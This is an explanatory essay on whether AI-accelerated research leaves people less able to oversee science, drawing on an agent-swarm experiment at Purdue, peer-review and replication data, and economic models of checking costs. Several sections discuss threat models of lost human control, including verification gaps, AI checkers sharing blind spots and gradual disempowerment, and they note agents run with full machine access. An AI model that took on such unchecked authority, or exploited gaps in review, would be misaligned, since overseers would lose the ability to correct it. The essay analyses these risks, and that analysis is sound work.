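# Does AI speed up research and daily life so much that people lose oversight of science?

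## What is human oversight of research, and how much of it was there before AI?

Human oversight of research is people's ability to see what is happening in science, judge it, and change or stop it. Researchers, funders, journals, ethics boards and regulators have long shared this job. Oversight has become a subject of its own because AI systems now produce papers, proofs, code and analyses faster than people can read them. If that continues, people might keep funding, signing and using research while having less and less influence over its content.

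In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Gusev and Bernal Neira describe using swarms of AI agents in their own research at Purdue University. AI agents are language models that run in a loop with access to tools, which lets them carry out long tasks, and a swarm is many agents working on one problem or field at the same time. The researchers assigned the swarms topics in optimization and physical science and gave them a collection of papers, some computers, and an instruction to make progress and not stop, but no scientific ideas. Within a few weeks the agents had produced 45 potential papers (22 of them complete drafts) and eight proposed programs of laboratory work in catalysis, a total of 1,699 pages. Checking whether each result is correct, new and fit for use would take one person more than seven months at three working days per item, and the researchers thought three days was probably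 too short.

They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, which makes the case more awkward. People can ignore noise, but results that are probably sound and that nobody has had time to check pile up in a review backlog, and someone eventually has to decide what to do with them.

### Five decisions

"Losing oversight" is too vague to test as it stands, because people can lose one kind of decision about research and keep another. At least five are worth separating, and before AI different people held them:

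1. Which question to study. Researchers proposed questions, and funders chose among the proposals, usually on the advice of other researchers.
2. Whether the work may go ahead. Ethics boards ruled on studies of people and animals, and safety committees on dangerous materials. A mathematician needed nobody's permission.
3. Whether to accept a result as true. The authors vouched for it first. Then came peer review, in which other researchers (referees) judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, and after that the slower verdict of everyone who tried to build on the paper.
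4. Whether to put the result to use. Regulators decided this for drugs; engineers, doctors, companies and governments decided it for most other things.
5. When to stop. Researchers dropped lines of work, funders declined to renew them, and in a clinical trial a monitoring committee could recommend an early end.

Formal roles don't always show what people do in practice. Referees, for instance, only advise editors, so the person who reads a paper most closely is often not the one who decides on it. In the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), Michael Callaham and Joseph Waeckerle compared 2,220 reviews of 770 medical manuscripts with the editors' decisions and found that 49% of the referees' recommendations matched.

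The five changed unevenly in the Purdue runs. The researchers set the scope, sometimes as wide as a whole field, and the agents chose the problems. Nobody had to approve the work, although the agents had full access to the machine they ran on, and Gusev and Bernal Neira concede that they gave security less thought than it deserves. Fresh agents reviewed every result, and some proofs were also checked with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written as code. Machines had therefore partly taken over the decision to accept results as true, at least until people caught up. People still controlled how the results were used, since the catalysis proposals need a laboratory and no one has run any of the experiments. People could also stop a run whenever they liked.

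The two researchers deliberately delegated all of this, meaning that they gave an AI system tasks along with some of the choices about how to do them. Other people would rule out some of this delegation. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* summarizes an essay in the bioethics institute's journal, which argues that funding awards and publication approvals may warrant strict limits on automation. The essay warns of a "responsibility gap", in which an error causes harm and no human is clearly answerable for it.

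### Effective say

A person can have the formal right to make a decision without having an effective say in the outcome. To have that say, they also need information about what the work involved and where it might be wrong, enough time to consider it, the skill to judge it, and the authority to enforce a refusal.

In one of the Purdue drafts, for example, the agents built software that computes lower bounds for hard optimization problems (guarantees that no solution can do better than a certain value). The software attaches a certificate to each bound, which is a file of evidence for a separate program to check. The agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. Another agent later audited the work and found that the checking program had been accepting steps it should have rejected. Some of the faulty inferences were off by no more than about two parts in ten billion.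 Rechecking the old records left 188 accepted bounds, and a fresh run certified 203. The justification for many of the original bounds had failed, although the audit did not show any of the bounds to be false.

Agents caught this error before any person had looked. Suppose a professor of optimization had signed off on the draft while it still claimed 269. The professor would have had the authority to refuse and the skill to follow the subject, but little time, with 52 other items waiting. The information provided would have been a statement that a program had verified the bounds, and the fault was in that program. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, would also have made approval more likely. The professor would have signed sincerely and missed the error. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that "from the outside a signature looks the same as a review."

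Before AI, some researchers were already signing articles without reading them critically or approving the final version, though on a smaller scale. Another abstract from the Peer Review Congress describes a survey of people who had signed articles with three or more authors in the Dutch Journal of Medicine in 1995. Of the 352 whose answers the researchers could analyze, 86% said they had read the article critically and 85% said they had approved the version for publication.

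### Keeping up and controlling

People in this debate often confuse keeping up with research and controlling it. Keeping up means reading and understanding all of it, while controlling it means deciding what gets done and what gets used. A graduate student can read every paper in a small field and have no control over it, and a minister can close a research program without having read any of its work.

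Before AI, nobody kept up with science as a whole, and sometimes nobody kept up with even a single result. Referees spent years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, but could not certify it. Although they had the information, plenty of time and a referee's full authority, the proof was more than they could follow. They still had control, because they could withhold their approval until there was better evidence, and a machine eventually checked the proof.

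Gusev and Bernal Neira make the same distinction with chess: no player can follow what a modern chess program is doing, but people still decide what to use chess programs for. They admit that the comparison slightly favors the optimistic view, because in chess nothing depends on the answer. People who use a result to decide whether to build a bridge or license a drug need some way to notice if it is wrong, and this has usually required at least a few people to understand it. Control does not require keeping up with everything, but people disagree about how much understanding it does require, and of which results.

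### How good the checking was

Measurements from before AI show that experts fell well short of reading everything and catching the mistakes, so AI's effect on oversight should be judged against that record.

The most direct evidence on peer review comes from trials in which researchers plant errors in a paper and count how many the referees find. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three test papers to 607 referees of the BMJ, a leading medical journal. Each paper contained nine major errors of method. The referees found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Training them made little difference. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who summarize several such trials, put the share of errors found at a quarter to a third.

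A journal normally asks more than one referee to review a paper. If three referees each found 30% of the errors independently, together they would find about 66%. In practice they would find fewer, because referees tend to spot the same errors. In all three of the BMJ papers, the error they caught most often was biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. The forms that journals gave referees did not always ask about the method, either. In a survey of clinical journals in the Peer Review Congress abstracts, 97% of the editors rated criteria such as the validity of the data as important, but only a third of the review forms asked about study design and 42% about statistics.

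Referees also worked quickly. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that in a training trial at the BMJ, untrained referees spent an average of about 109 minutes on each manuscript and trained referees 117. At two hours an item, one person could referee all 53 items in the Purdue backlog in under three weeks. It comes to seven months because the agents' work is held to a higher standard than journals usually apply, and perhaps because it is harder to read than a medical paper. Anyone who refereed the backlog at the usual speed should expect to miss errors as often as journal referees do.

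Agreement between referees was weak too. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. On one common measure, agreement accounted for about a third of the variation in referees' ratings (0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement). On another, which corrects for agreement by chance, the score was 0.17. The larger studies, which deserve more trust, tended to report less agreement. Whether a paper was accepted therefore depended heavily on which referees it happened to get, though some disagreement is useful, since an editor may deliberately ask both a statistician and a clinician.

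NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested how consistent its own decisions were. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that in 2021 two separate committees judged the same 882 papers and disagreed about whether to accept 203 of them, or 23%. In 2014 the figure was 26%, on 166 papers. Because each committee rejected more than three quarters of its papers, committees accepting the same share at random would have disagreed on only about 35%. Of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected roughly half.

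Funding decisions also relied on reviewers who often disagreed. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites reliabilities for a single reviewer of 0.19 in the sciences, 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences and about 0.23 in medical research, although two other studies found more agreement, one as high as 0.80. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, looked for causes of disagreement in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors they examined had only small effects.

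Replication tests research results after publication. Researchers repeat a study with new evidence to see whether the effect turns up again. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported on repeats of 100 studies from three psychology journals. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) did the same for 18 experiments from two leading economics journals. The broadest attempt so far, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), covers 164 papers from 54 journals. All the original papers had passed peer review and appeared by 2018.

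| Project | Original papers | Significant result again, same direction | Range on other measures | Size of effect (correlation), original and repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 100 studies in psychology, 2008 | 36% | 39–68% | 0.40 and 0.20 (means) |
| Camerer and colleagues | 18 experiments in economics, 2011–2014 | 61% | 67–78% | 0.47 and 0.28 (means) |
| *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* | 164 papers in six disciplines, 2009–2018 | 49% | 29–75% | 0.25 and 0.10 (medians) |

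A replication can fail even when the original finding is true, because it can miss a real effect or differ from the original study in some way that matters. The wide ranges in the table also show how much the success rate depends on what counts as success. The shrinking of effects in replications is harder to explain in these ways.

Other fields have less complete records. The Open Science Collaboration mentions two industrial laboratories that could reproduce only 11% and 25% of landmark findings in cell biology, but the laboratories didn't publish enough detail to show why. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2018 attempt to reproduce computational results from 204 papers in the journal *Science*, which succeeded for 26%. They found few comparable figures for mathematical proofs, though individual errors have been documented. For example, physicists relied on a theorem called the generalized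 quantum Stein's lemma for thirteen years before anyone noticed a gap in the proof.

Any loss of oversight has to be measured against the oversight that existed before AI. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that AI review should be compared with actual peer review, not an ideal version of it, and that seems right for accuracy. Replacing a referee who misses two thirds of a paper's major errors with an AI reviewer that misses half of them would not make review less accurate.

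Oversight involves authority as well as accuracy. A funder whose reviewers barely agree with one another still controls the money. Referees and editors were often wrong, but a person made each decision, and another person could question or overturn it. Before AI, people had close to complete authority over research, if only because there was nobody else to make the decisions, but their accuracy was mediocre. A loss of oversight could therefore mean that more errors get through or that some decisions can no longer be changed by any person, and people could lose that authority even while errors become less common.

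The trials of peer review also leave out the check that came before it. Someone on the team had usually spent months producing the result and had to understand it to do so. A referee who catches three errors in nine is tolerable as a second check after that person. When AI agents do the work and nobody has read it, the referee is the first person to check it, and none of these studies measured how well science does with peer review alone.

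## Why would faster production leave people with less say?

Faster production could weaken people's say over research by using up the time they have to check it. It could also leave fewer people able to do the checking and increase what is lost by waiting for them. These are theoretical arguments, and some of their assumptions are doubtful.

### The backlog

Suppose that researchers in a field produce P results a month, that they have C hours a month for checking, and that a full check takes h hours per result. The share of results they can check fully is

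the smaller of 1 and C / (P × h).

Suppose a field produces 1,000 results a month, each takes six hours to check, and its researchers have 6,000 hours a month for checking. They can check everything. If AI doubles production to 2,000 results and nothing else changes, checking them all would take 12,000 hours, so the researchers could fully check only half. They could check 1,000 properly and add the other 1,000 to a backlog every month, or they could look at all 2,000 but spend half as long on each. If better tools then cut a full check to three hours, they could check all 2,000 properly.

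Whether a backlog forms depends on how fast production grows relative to checking capacity (C divided by h). If production grows by 20% a year and capacity by 5%, a field that starts out just keeping up can check only about half of its new results after five years. If capacity also grows by 20%, the field can still check all of them.

If reviewers take half as much care, the loss is less visible because every paper still gets a review. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) includes a model in which reviewers' judgments become noisier as submissions outpace them. In that model, even a moderate increase in noise lowers the quality of accepted papers by 14%.

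Delays also begin before production reaches reviewers' capacity. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) models review as a queue in which a paper's average time under review is 1 divided by the difference between capacity and arrivals. If reviewers can handle 1,000 papers a month and 900 arrive, a paper spends about seven hours in the queue on average. At 990 it spends three days, and at 999 a month. At 1,000 or more the queue never settles. Real journals are far slower for other reasons, but in most queues near full capacity, a small increase in arrivals causes a long delay.

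People lose influence when they use results that nobody has checked, or when they no longer choose which results to read. A backlog alone doesn't take decisions away from them, since a regulator, for example, can leave a drug unlicensed until somebody has checked the evidence. But in the example, reviewers have to leave out half the results each month, and an AI system might well rank the results for them. Bichler and Gopal assume that such a system only applies standards of importance that researchers have set. If it inferred its own standards from past decisions, people would still approve every paper, but only from a list the system had drawn up.

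### More reviewers, or fewer

The example assumes that the number of checking hours stays fixed, which is a strong assumption. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025) simulates AI-driven submissions to journals and finds that much of the backlog would ease if journals could expand in proportion to the submissions they receive. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) describes a scheme in which one author of each submission serves as a reader, so the number of readers grows with the number of papers. This works if the extra papers come from extra people. But a researcher who uses agents to write ten papers instead of one would have ten times as many papers to read, with no extra time to read them.

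Reviewers could also spend fewer hours checking papers, according to Achim's model in *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026). Editors can't directly see how good a paper is before review, so they rely partly on its scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive the project looks. This helped because large projects used to take too much effort for weaker researchers to imitate. Easier production removes that obstacle. Editors can respond by demanding still larger projects, which take longer to review, or by accepting that they will separate strong work from weak work less well. Either way, an hour of reviewing establishes less knowledge. Reviewers are volunteers, and in the model they offer less time when they expect it to do less good.

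Beyond some level of technology, then, both reviewing time and verified knowledge stop rising and may fall. The loss is worse because reviewers withdraw. In one version of the model, their withdrawal makes it about a third larger if 10% more reviewing time would yield 5% more verified knowledge.

Achim's result depends on editors being unable to observe a paper's quality. If they could, easier production would never reduce reviewing time or verified knowledge, and might increase both. Achim also assumes that AI makes papers easier to write without reducing what reviewers give up for each hour of reviewing. The bottleneck comes from how journals sort papers, which they can change. In the model, better checking tools, more informative screening before review, and submission fees that rise with a project's scope all ease the problem.

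### When it pays not to check

None of this explains why anyone would use an unchecked result. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer an explanation based on two costs. For any task, they compare the cost of having AI do it (c_A) with the cost of having a person check it (c_H):

c_A = H / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

c_H = w × t_fb / S_nm

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | How complex the task is, in terms of how much someone would have to measure to get it right |
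| K_C | Computing power |
| A | Public knowledge, such as published papers |
| K_IP | Private knowledge, such as a company's own data |
| w | The expert's wage, or what the expert could earn by doing something else |
| t_fb | How long it takes for the truth about the result to come out |
| S_nm | The expert's accumulated experience |

A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the human wage. It can afford to have a person check the output when the check costs less than its checking budget. Doubling computing power halves the cost of automation but doesn't directly change the cost of checking. More experienced people check faster, but they may also charge more. If an expert with twice the experience checks twice as fast but charges three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more.

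Checking is easier when the truth comes out quickly. Catalini and colleagues give protein folding and mathematical proofs as examples, and contrast them with thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could establish its long-term effects. Under their formula, if two results each take an afternoon to read, but one takes a year to prove right or wrong and the other takes ten, the second costs ten times as much to check. They argue that the checker remains responsible until the outcome is known. That makes sense for someone who insures a drug or signs off on a bridge, but much less for a referee, who rarely faces consequences for a mistake.

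The dangerous tasks are those that AI can do cheaply but that are too expensive for people to check. A firm may still profit by going ahead with them. Suppose checking an AI-written safety analysis costs $1,000, one analysis in 50 is wrong, and a wrong one does $100,000 of damage. The expected damage is $2,000 per analysis, so checking is worth it for society. If the firm would pay for only 30% of the damage, its expected loss is $600, and it saves money by not checking. Catalini and colleagues expect the firm's share to approach zero where the law is weak or where the harm is delayed and spread over many people. Checking also creates tools and precedents that a firm's competitors can use for free, which gives every firm another reason to check too little.

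Something similar happens in research, where the reward is credit rather than profit. Authors benefit from a paper as soon as it appears, while much of the harm from an error falls on people who later build on the work.

Catalini and colleagues point out that the law can change these incentives. If firms had to pay for all the damage, or insure against it, they would compete on how reliably they could guarantee their output, and checking would become part of what they sell. Whether unchecked use is profitable therefore depends on both the technology and who pays for mistakes.

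### Measuring the danger

Catalini and colleagues summarize the problem as the measurability gap, the share of tasks that AI can do affordably (m_A) minus the share that people can check affordably (m_H). They expect the gap to widen as computing power grows.

The gap can understate the danger, because the two shares may cover different tasks. Imagine ten tasks, of which AI can do six and people can check five, with four tasks on both lists. The gap is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, but AI can do two tasks that people can't check, so the share at risk is 0.2. The gap is too small because the one task that people can check but AI can't do offsets one of those two in the subtraction.

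If people could check eight of the ten tasks, but still only four of those AI can do, the gap would be −0.2 and the share at risk would still be 0.2. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative and that the risk comes from the tasks AI does that people can't affordably check. But they use the gap to predict how far AI systems will drift from what people want, and their equation gives no drift when the gap is negative. The share at risk is the better measure until AI can do every task, at which point the two measures agree. That is the case that interests Catalini and colleagues most.

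Unchecked work can still be good. In the first example, people leave a third of AI's six tasks unchecked. If each task makes up an equal share of AI's work, and a tenth of the unchecked work departs from what people wanted, about 3% of all its work is harmful. But doubling the amount of AI work doubles the total harm, even if the percentages stay the same.

### Fewer people who can check

The cost of checking depends on people's experience, which they have to keep renewing. Catalini and colleagues argue that experts develop judgment by doing routine work when they are young, so automating this work cuts off the future supply of checkers. They call this the missing junior loop. In their simplified equation, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice, and shrinks by a fixed fraction each year. It levels off at the total yearly time spent on both activities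 divided by that fraction.

Suppose people spend 0.4 of their time on routine work and 0.1 on practice, and lose 10% of their experience a year. Experience settles at 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. If AI reduces routine work to 0.1, experience eventually falls to 2, and a check costs 2.5 times as much at the same wage. The decline is slow enough that experience is still 3.8 after five years, so a field could seem to have plenty of experts long after it stopped training them. Raising practice to 0.4 would prevent the decline, but someone would have to pay for practice that produces nothing but experience.

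The argument is plausible for research, where students learn to recognize suspicious results partly by producing some themselves. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the claim that firms hire fewer juniors, but it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking, and it isn't about scientists.

Their equation also assumes that people gain no experience from checking work. This implies that a student who spent every day finding errors in the work of AI agents would learn nothing, which can't be entirely right. The size of the problem depends on how much people learn from checking compared with doing. If checking teaches a good deal, AI could even give students more training material than they have ever had.

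### If checking gets cheaper too

The most direct reply to this argument is that AI can check work as well as produce it. In the backlog model, h would then fall along with the cost of production, and the share checked could stay at 100% however fast the field grew. Catalini and colleagues include this possibility in their equations, where the cost of an AI check falls toward zero as computing power grows.

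Catalini and colleagues worry that an AI checker will share the blind spots of the AI that did the work. Suppose 100 results in 1,000 are wrong. A checker that misses a fifth of them lets 20 through, while one that tends to make the same mistakes as that AI might miss four fifths and let 80 through. In both cases researchers would report that they had checked everything. Catalini and colleagues assume that this effect is large but don't measure it. It should be much smaller when the checker uses a different method, as a proof assistant does.

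Prose is harder to check than a formal proof. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that judging whether a written claim is valid takes a lot of work for both people and AI systems. It cites tests in which AI systems did poorly at finding significant errors in published papers, though the tests predate today's best models.

AI can also save time by screening out bad results before experts see them, which is the purpose of the verifier in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026). The time saved depends on how many results are bad. The field with 2,000 results a month has 6,000 hours of expert time to check them. If 1,600 of the results are wrong and a screen removes three quarters of those, 800 remain, and experts can check them all in 4,800 hours. If only 200 are wrong, the same screen leaves 1,850 results, and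 experts can check just 54% of them. Screening therefore saves less time as AI gets more accurate, and a backlog of mostly sound work, like the one at Purdue, is the hardest kind to reduce this way.

Bichler and Gopal conclude that AI checking shortens journal review only if it saves more reviewing time than the extra submissions take up. Many of those submissions may be correct but unimportant, so a check for errors won't remove them. Faster checking would solve the time problem if it kept pace with production, but the theory neither guarantees this nor rules it out.

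### Competition

Even people who could check a result may feel that competition leaves them no time to. Two teams might be racing to publish the same discovery, when a proper check takes three months and the credit goes to whoever publishes first. If both check, they have an even chance, but if only one does, it loses. Each team therefore has a reason to skip the check, and if both skip it, their chances are even again but neither result has been checked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about companies, which would be at a serious disadvantage if they kept strict human oversight while competitors handed AI systems substantial control.

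Catalini and colleagues apply the same logic to rival countries. In their formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and safety work slows capability down. They conclude that both countries will cut safety to the minimum. But this follows mainly from leaving accidents out of the formula, which makes more capability always better, even for a country with no rival. They defend the omission by saying that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment a future one. That may describe how governments think, but it isn't a reason to expect every competitor to behave this way.

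The best objection to the competition argument is that teams can also lose by being wrong. A team that announces a false proof will regret it if a rival can check it the same afternoon with Lean, a proof-checking program. But a team that wrongly predicts a drug's effects ten years from now may collect grants and prizes before anyone finds the error. Competition should therefore weaken checking most where errors come to light slowly, and it may strengthen checking in some fast-moving fields. A rule that makes every team wait for checks also helps, because a team that waits doesn't fall behind its rivals.

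### Losing influence by ordinary delegation

Kulveit and colleagues also describe how people could lose influence without a race or a sudden event. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work. That need gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. If AI replaces the work, this influence disappears. People's deliberate influence then weakens too, because whoever gains economic power can use it to shape laws and opinion. They argue that this could end in a permanent loss of human control, without any AI system seeking power.

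They concentrate on the economy, culture and the state, and mention only in passing that similar arguments could apply to research, but the extension is easy. Funders have always needed scientists to carry out their plans, and scientists could refuse, raise the alarm or lose interest in a project that was going nowhere. A funder who can hire AI agents needs far less cooperation from scientists.

People could also lose influence within a single laboratory. Suppose its head lets agents search the literature, which saves weeks. The agents now know the literature best, so it makes sense to let them rank the hypotheses, and later choose the experiments. The head could reverse any of these steps, but after some years nobody in the laboratory may know the subject well enough to suggest a different question. Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over,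 which would speed up the loss of expertise. The head could lose any effective say while keeping the formal right to decide, even if there were no backlog and every result were correct.

Jedlička (2026) makes the strongest objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that reinforces the trend and treat people as onlookers. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who won limits on AI in 2023. Countries also have different laws and institutions, so a single worldwide loss of human influence is unlikely.

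Such resistance already exists in research. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* reports that, for 2027, the machine-learning conference ICLR has limited submissions to 20 per author and the computer-vision conference CVPR has limited them to 25. Organizers set these limits because they saw papers being produced faster than they could be reviewed.

Jedlička argues convincingly that the loss is not inevitable or uniform, but the objection is a weaker reason to expect that people will stop it in time. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues answer the same objection by arguing that noticing a trend isn't enough when economic and political pressures support each other. People also resist what hurts them. Conference organizers acted because reviewers were overloaded, and workers protest when they lose their jobs. Resistance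 is least likely where delegation works well, because the head of a laboratory whose agents choose good experiments has no such complaint.

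## How much has AI speeded up research?

AI has clearly speeded up the writing of papers and code. In some fields it has also speeded up the discovery of results that hold up, though other fields show no sign of this yet. There is little evidence that people are putting new knowledge to use much sooner. These three speeds can differ a great deal. For example, a chemist with AI agents might write ten times as many papers and find twice as many reactions that work, without any of those reactions reaching a factory earlier.

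The three speeds also put pressure on different people. More papers mean more work for referees and editors, whether or not the papers are good, while more reliable results add work for the regulators, engineers and others who have to decide what to do with them.

### What a swarm produced in a few weeks

The Purdue experiment shows how little effort faster output now takes. Earlier in 2026, Gusev and Bernal Neira had built several generations of their own research tools, in which they directed the agents, pointed them to papers and checked each result before the work moved on. None of these tools got far enough for anyone to judge. The agents did much better once the researchers stopped directing them and followed a procedure with three parts:

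1. Define the problem. The narrowest scope was a single topic, quantum interior-point methods (a way of solving optimization problems on quantum computers). The widest was a whole field, such as mixed-integer nonlinear programming, which covers optimization problems where some quantities must be whole numbers.
2. Provide resources. The agents usually built their own collection of papers first, and they could install any software they wanted. The researchers advise against choosing the papers for them, because that builds in a person's guesses about what will matter.
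3. Ask for progress and set no end point. The prompt told the agents that a publishable result was only a milestone. It also required the reviews by fresh agents, which had no memory of the work.

After that, the two researchers mostly restarted sessions, asked for papers and formal proofs, and chose which of the agents' suggested topics to write up. Everything ran on one machine with four subscriptions costing $800 a month in total. The researchers roughly estimate that the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000 at the AI companies' metered prices. That is about $280 for each of the 53 items the agents produced, probably less than an expert would charge for three days spent checking one.

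| Area | Potential papers | Complete drafts | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer nonlinear programming | 22 | 14 | 937 |
| Quantum interior-point methods | 15 | 5 | 567 |
| Molecular thermodynamics | 4 | 1 | 49 |
| Transport theory (how heat and matter move) | 2 | 1 | 54 |
| Aggregation kinetics (how particles clump together) | 2 | 1 | 59 |
| Catalysis | 8 proposed laboratory programs | none | 33 |
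| Total | 45 papers and 8 programs | 22 | 1,699 |

The term "potential papers" overstates how developed some of the 45 are, since 14 exist only as notes and a single summary document covers another nine.

Most of the claimed advances are of ordinary size. One draft, for example, is about how large a heat reservoir must be for a system of N particles with two coexisting phases to behave as if the reservoir were infinite. Earlier work had shown that a size of order N² is enough. According to the draft, the exact scale is N^(3/2), which for 10,000 particles means a million instead of a hundred million, ignoring constant factors. A few of the claimed advances are larger, including a disproof of a published conjecture.

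The researchers had found no major errors in the part of this output they had checked, but no person had reviewed most of it when they released it, so they couldn't judge from that part how much of the rest is sound. Some results have machine-checked proofs, though the researchers had not yet confirmed that the statements proved match the claims in the drafts. They expect the drafts to do about as well as a batch of human submissions, but they describe this as an expectation rather than a finding. The seven months for a full review is also their estimate.

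Research could still be much faster after counting review time. A researcher who writes four papers a year would need about 11 years to write 45. Producing them in one month and checking them in seven and a half would be about 16 times faster, if every paper passed. If a proper check took three weeks per item instead of three days, it would be three or four times faster. The speed-up therefore depends mostly on how long a check takes and what share of papers pass, neither of which has been measured.

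Fully automated papers were much less common a year and a half earlier. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes how the team submitted three AI-written papers to a 2025 machine-learning workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. One scored high enough for acceptance, but the team judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

### Do researchers who use AI publish more?

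The Purdue runs show what two people could do when they tried. The effect on researchers in general is harder to measure because most don't announce when they start using AI.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints (papers made public before peer review) posted to three archives between January 2018 and June 2024. They had an early ChatGPT model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and recorded how its word choices differed from those in the originals. They then counted authors as AI users from the first month one of their abstracts showed similar word choices, and compared them with similar authors whose abstracts never did. They left out the core AI fields, where research was growing rapidly anyway.

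After researchers adopted AI, their output was 36.2% higher on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science. It was 52.9% higher on bioRxiv, a biology archive, and 59.8% higher on SSRN, which covers social science and law. Output rose most, by 43% to 89%, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. It rose by 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This pattern would make sense if AI helped mainly by making it easier to write in English.

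Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show AI caused the increase. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) point out in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that the way the original study dates AI adoption would produce an increase even if AI had no effect.

Suppose a useless detector flags one paper in five at random. An author who posts three papers in a month has a 49% chance of at least one flag, compared with 20% for an author who posts one. The first flag therefore tends to come in a busy month. Every month between ChatGPT's release and that first flag must also be free of flags, so those months tend to be quiet ones. Output then returns to its usual level, which looks like a rise. In the simplest case, where output varies at random around a fixed average, it appears to rise by a factor of

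1 / (1 − p),

where p is the share of papers the detector flags. If p is 0.2, output seems to go up by 25%, and if p is 0.3, by 43%.

Renault and colleagues then tested this on real arXiv data. Their reconstruction of the original study gave an average rise in output of about 43%. When they replaced the AI detector with a search for the ordinary words "data", "paper" and "find", the rise was about 45%. Using random flags instead gave about 35%. When they applied the AI detector to the years 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed, output still seemed to rise by about 12%.

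These tests mean that the original figures shouldn't be used as estimates of how much AI raised output. They don't show that AI had no effect, and Renault and colleagues don't claim that they do. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about this line of research as a whole. It describes another estimate, of 15% higher productivity in 2023 and 36% in 2024, which also depends on inferring AI use from the text of papers.

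Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, looked at total arXiv submissions rather than individual adoption of AI. Outside computer science, submissions grew at their usual rate of about 8% a year until late 2025, then jumped well above trend. This suggests that chatbots changed how people wrote papers more than how many they wrote, and that the agents released in late 2025 increased the number. The size of the jump depends on the comparison. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) puts mathematics 37% above its pre-2022 trend but only 12% above a weighted mix of other fields.

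For Contaldi's own paper, an AI agent retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in about three and three-quarter hours. Contaldi interacted with the agent some 60 times and estimates that the same work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

Researchers can each have more papers to their names without doing more research. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found that output per author on arXiv had risen since November 2022, but mostly because each paper had more authors. If five colleagues who each write one paper a year start adding one another's names, each will have five papers a year without the group doing any extra work. Brand also found that papers didn't contain more figures, tables or theorems than before.

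### Feeling faster and being faster

One could also ask researchers how much time AI saves them, but people are poor judges of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has compared perceived and measured speed among software developers. The developers aren't scientists, but much scientific work now involves writing code, and few other jobs have been measured so carefully.

In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced developers listed tasks they meant to do on their own projects. METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

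Those tools are long out of date. METR (2026) repeated the trial, starting in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (uncertainty range: 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no change.

METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would take equally long by hand. If AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, it saves 26% overall. A trial that leaves out those two will show a saving of only 10%.

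METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that the newer models "cause material acceleration", but also that this kind of trial has become unreliable. The evidence that the models speed up work is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how much they speed it up.

Between February and April 2026, METR next surveyed 349 technical workers, more than half of them researchers, academics or PhD students, about how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that they did tasks three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of what they produced, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The gap makes sense if people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher might build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, but the display might add almost nothing to the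 project.

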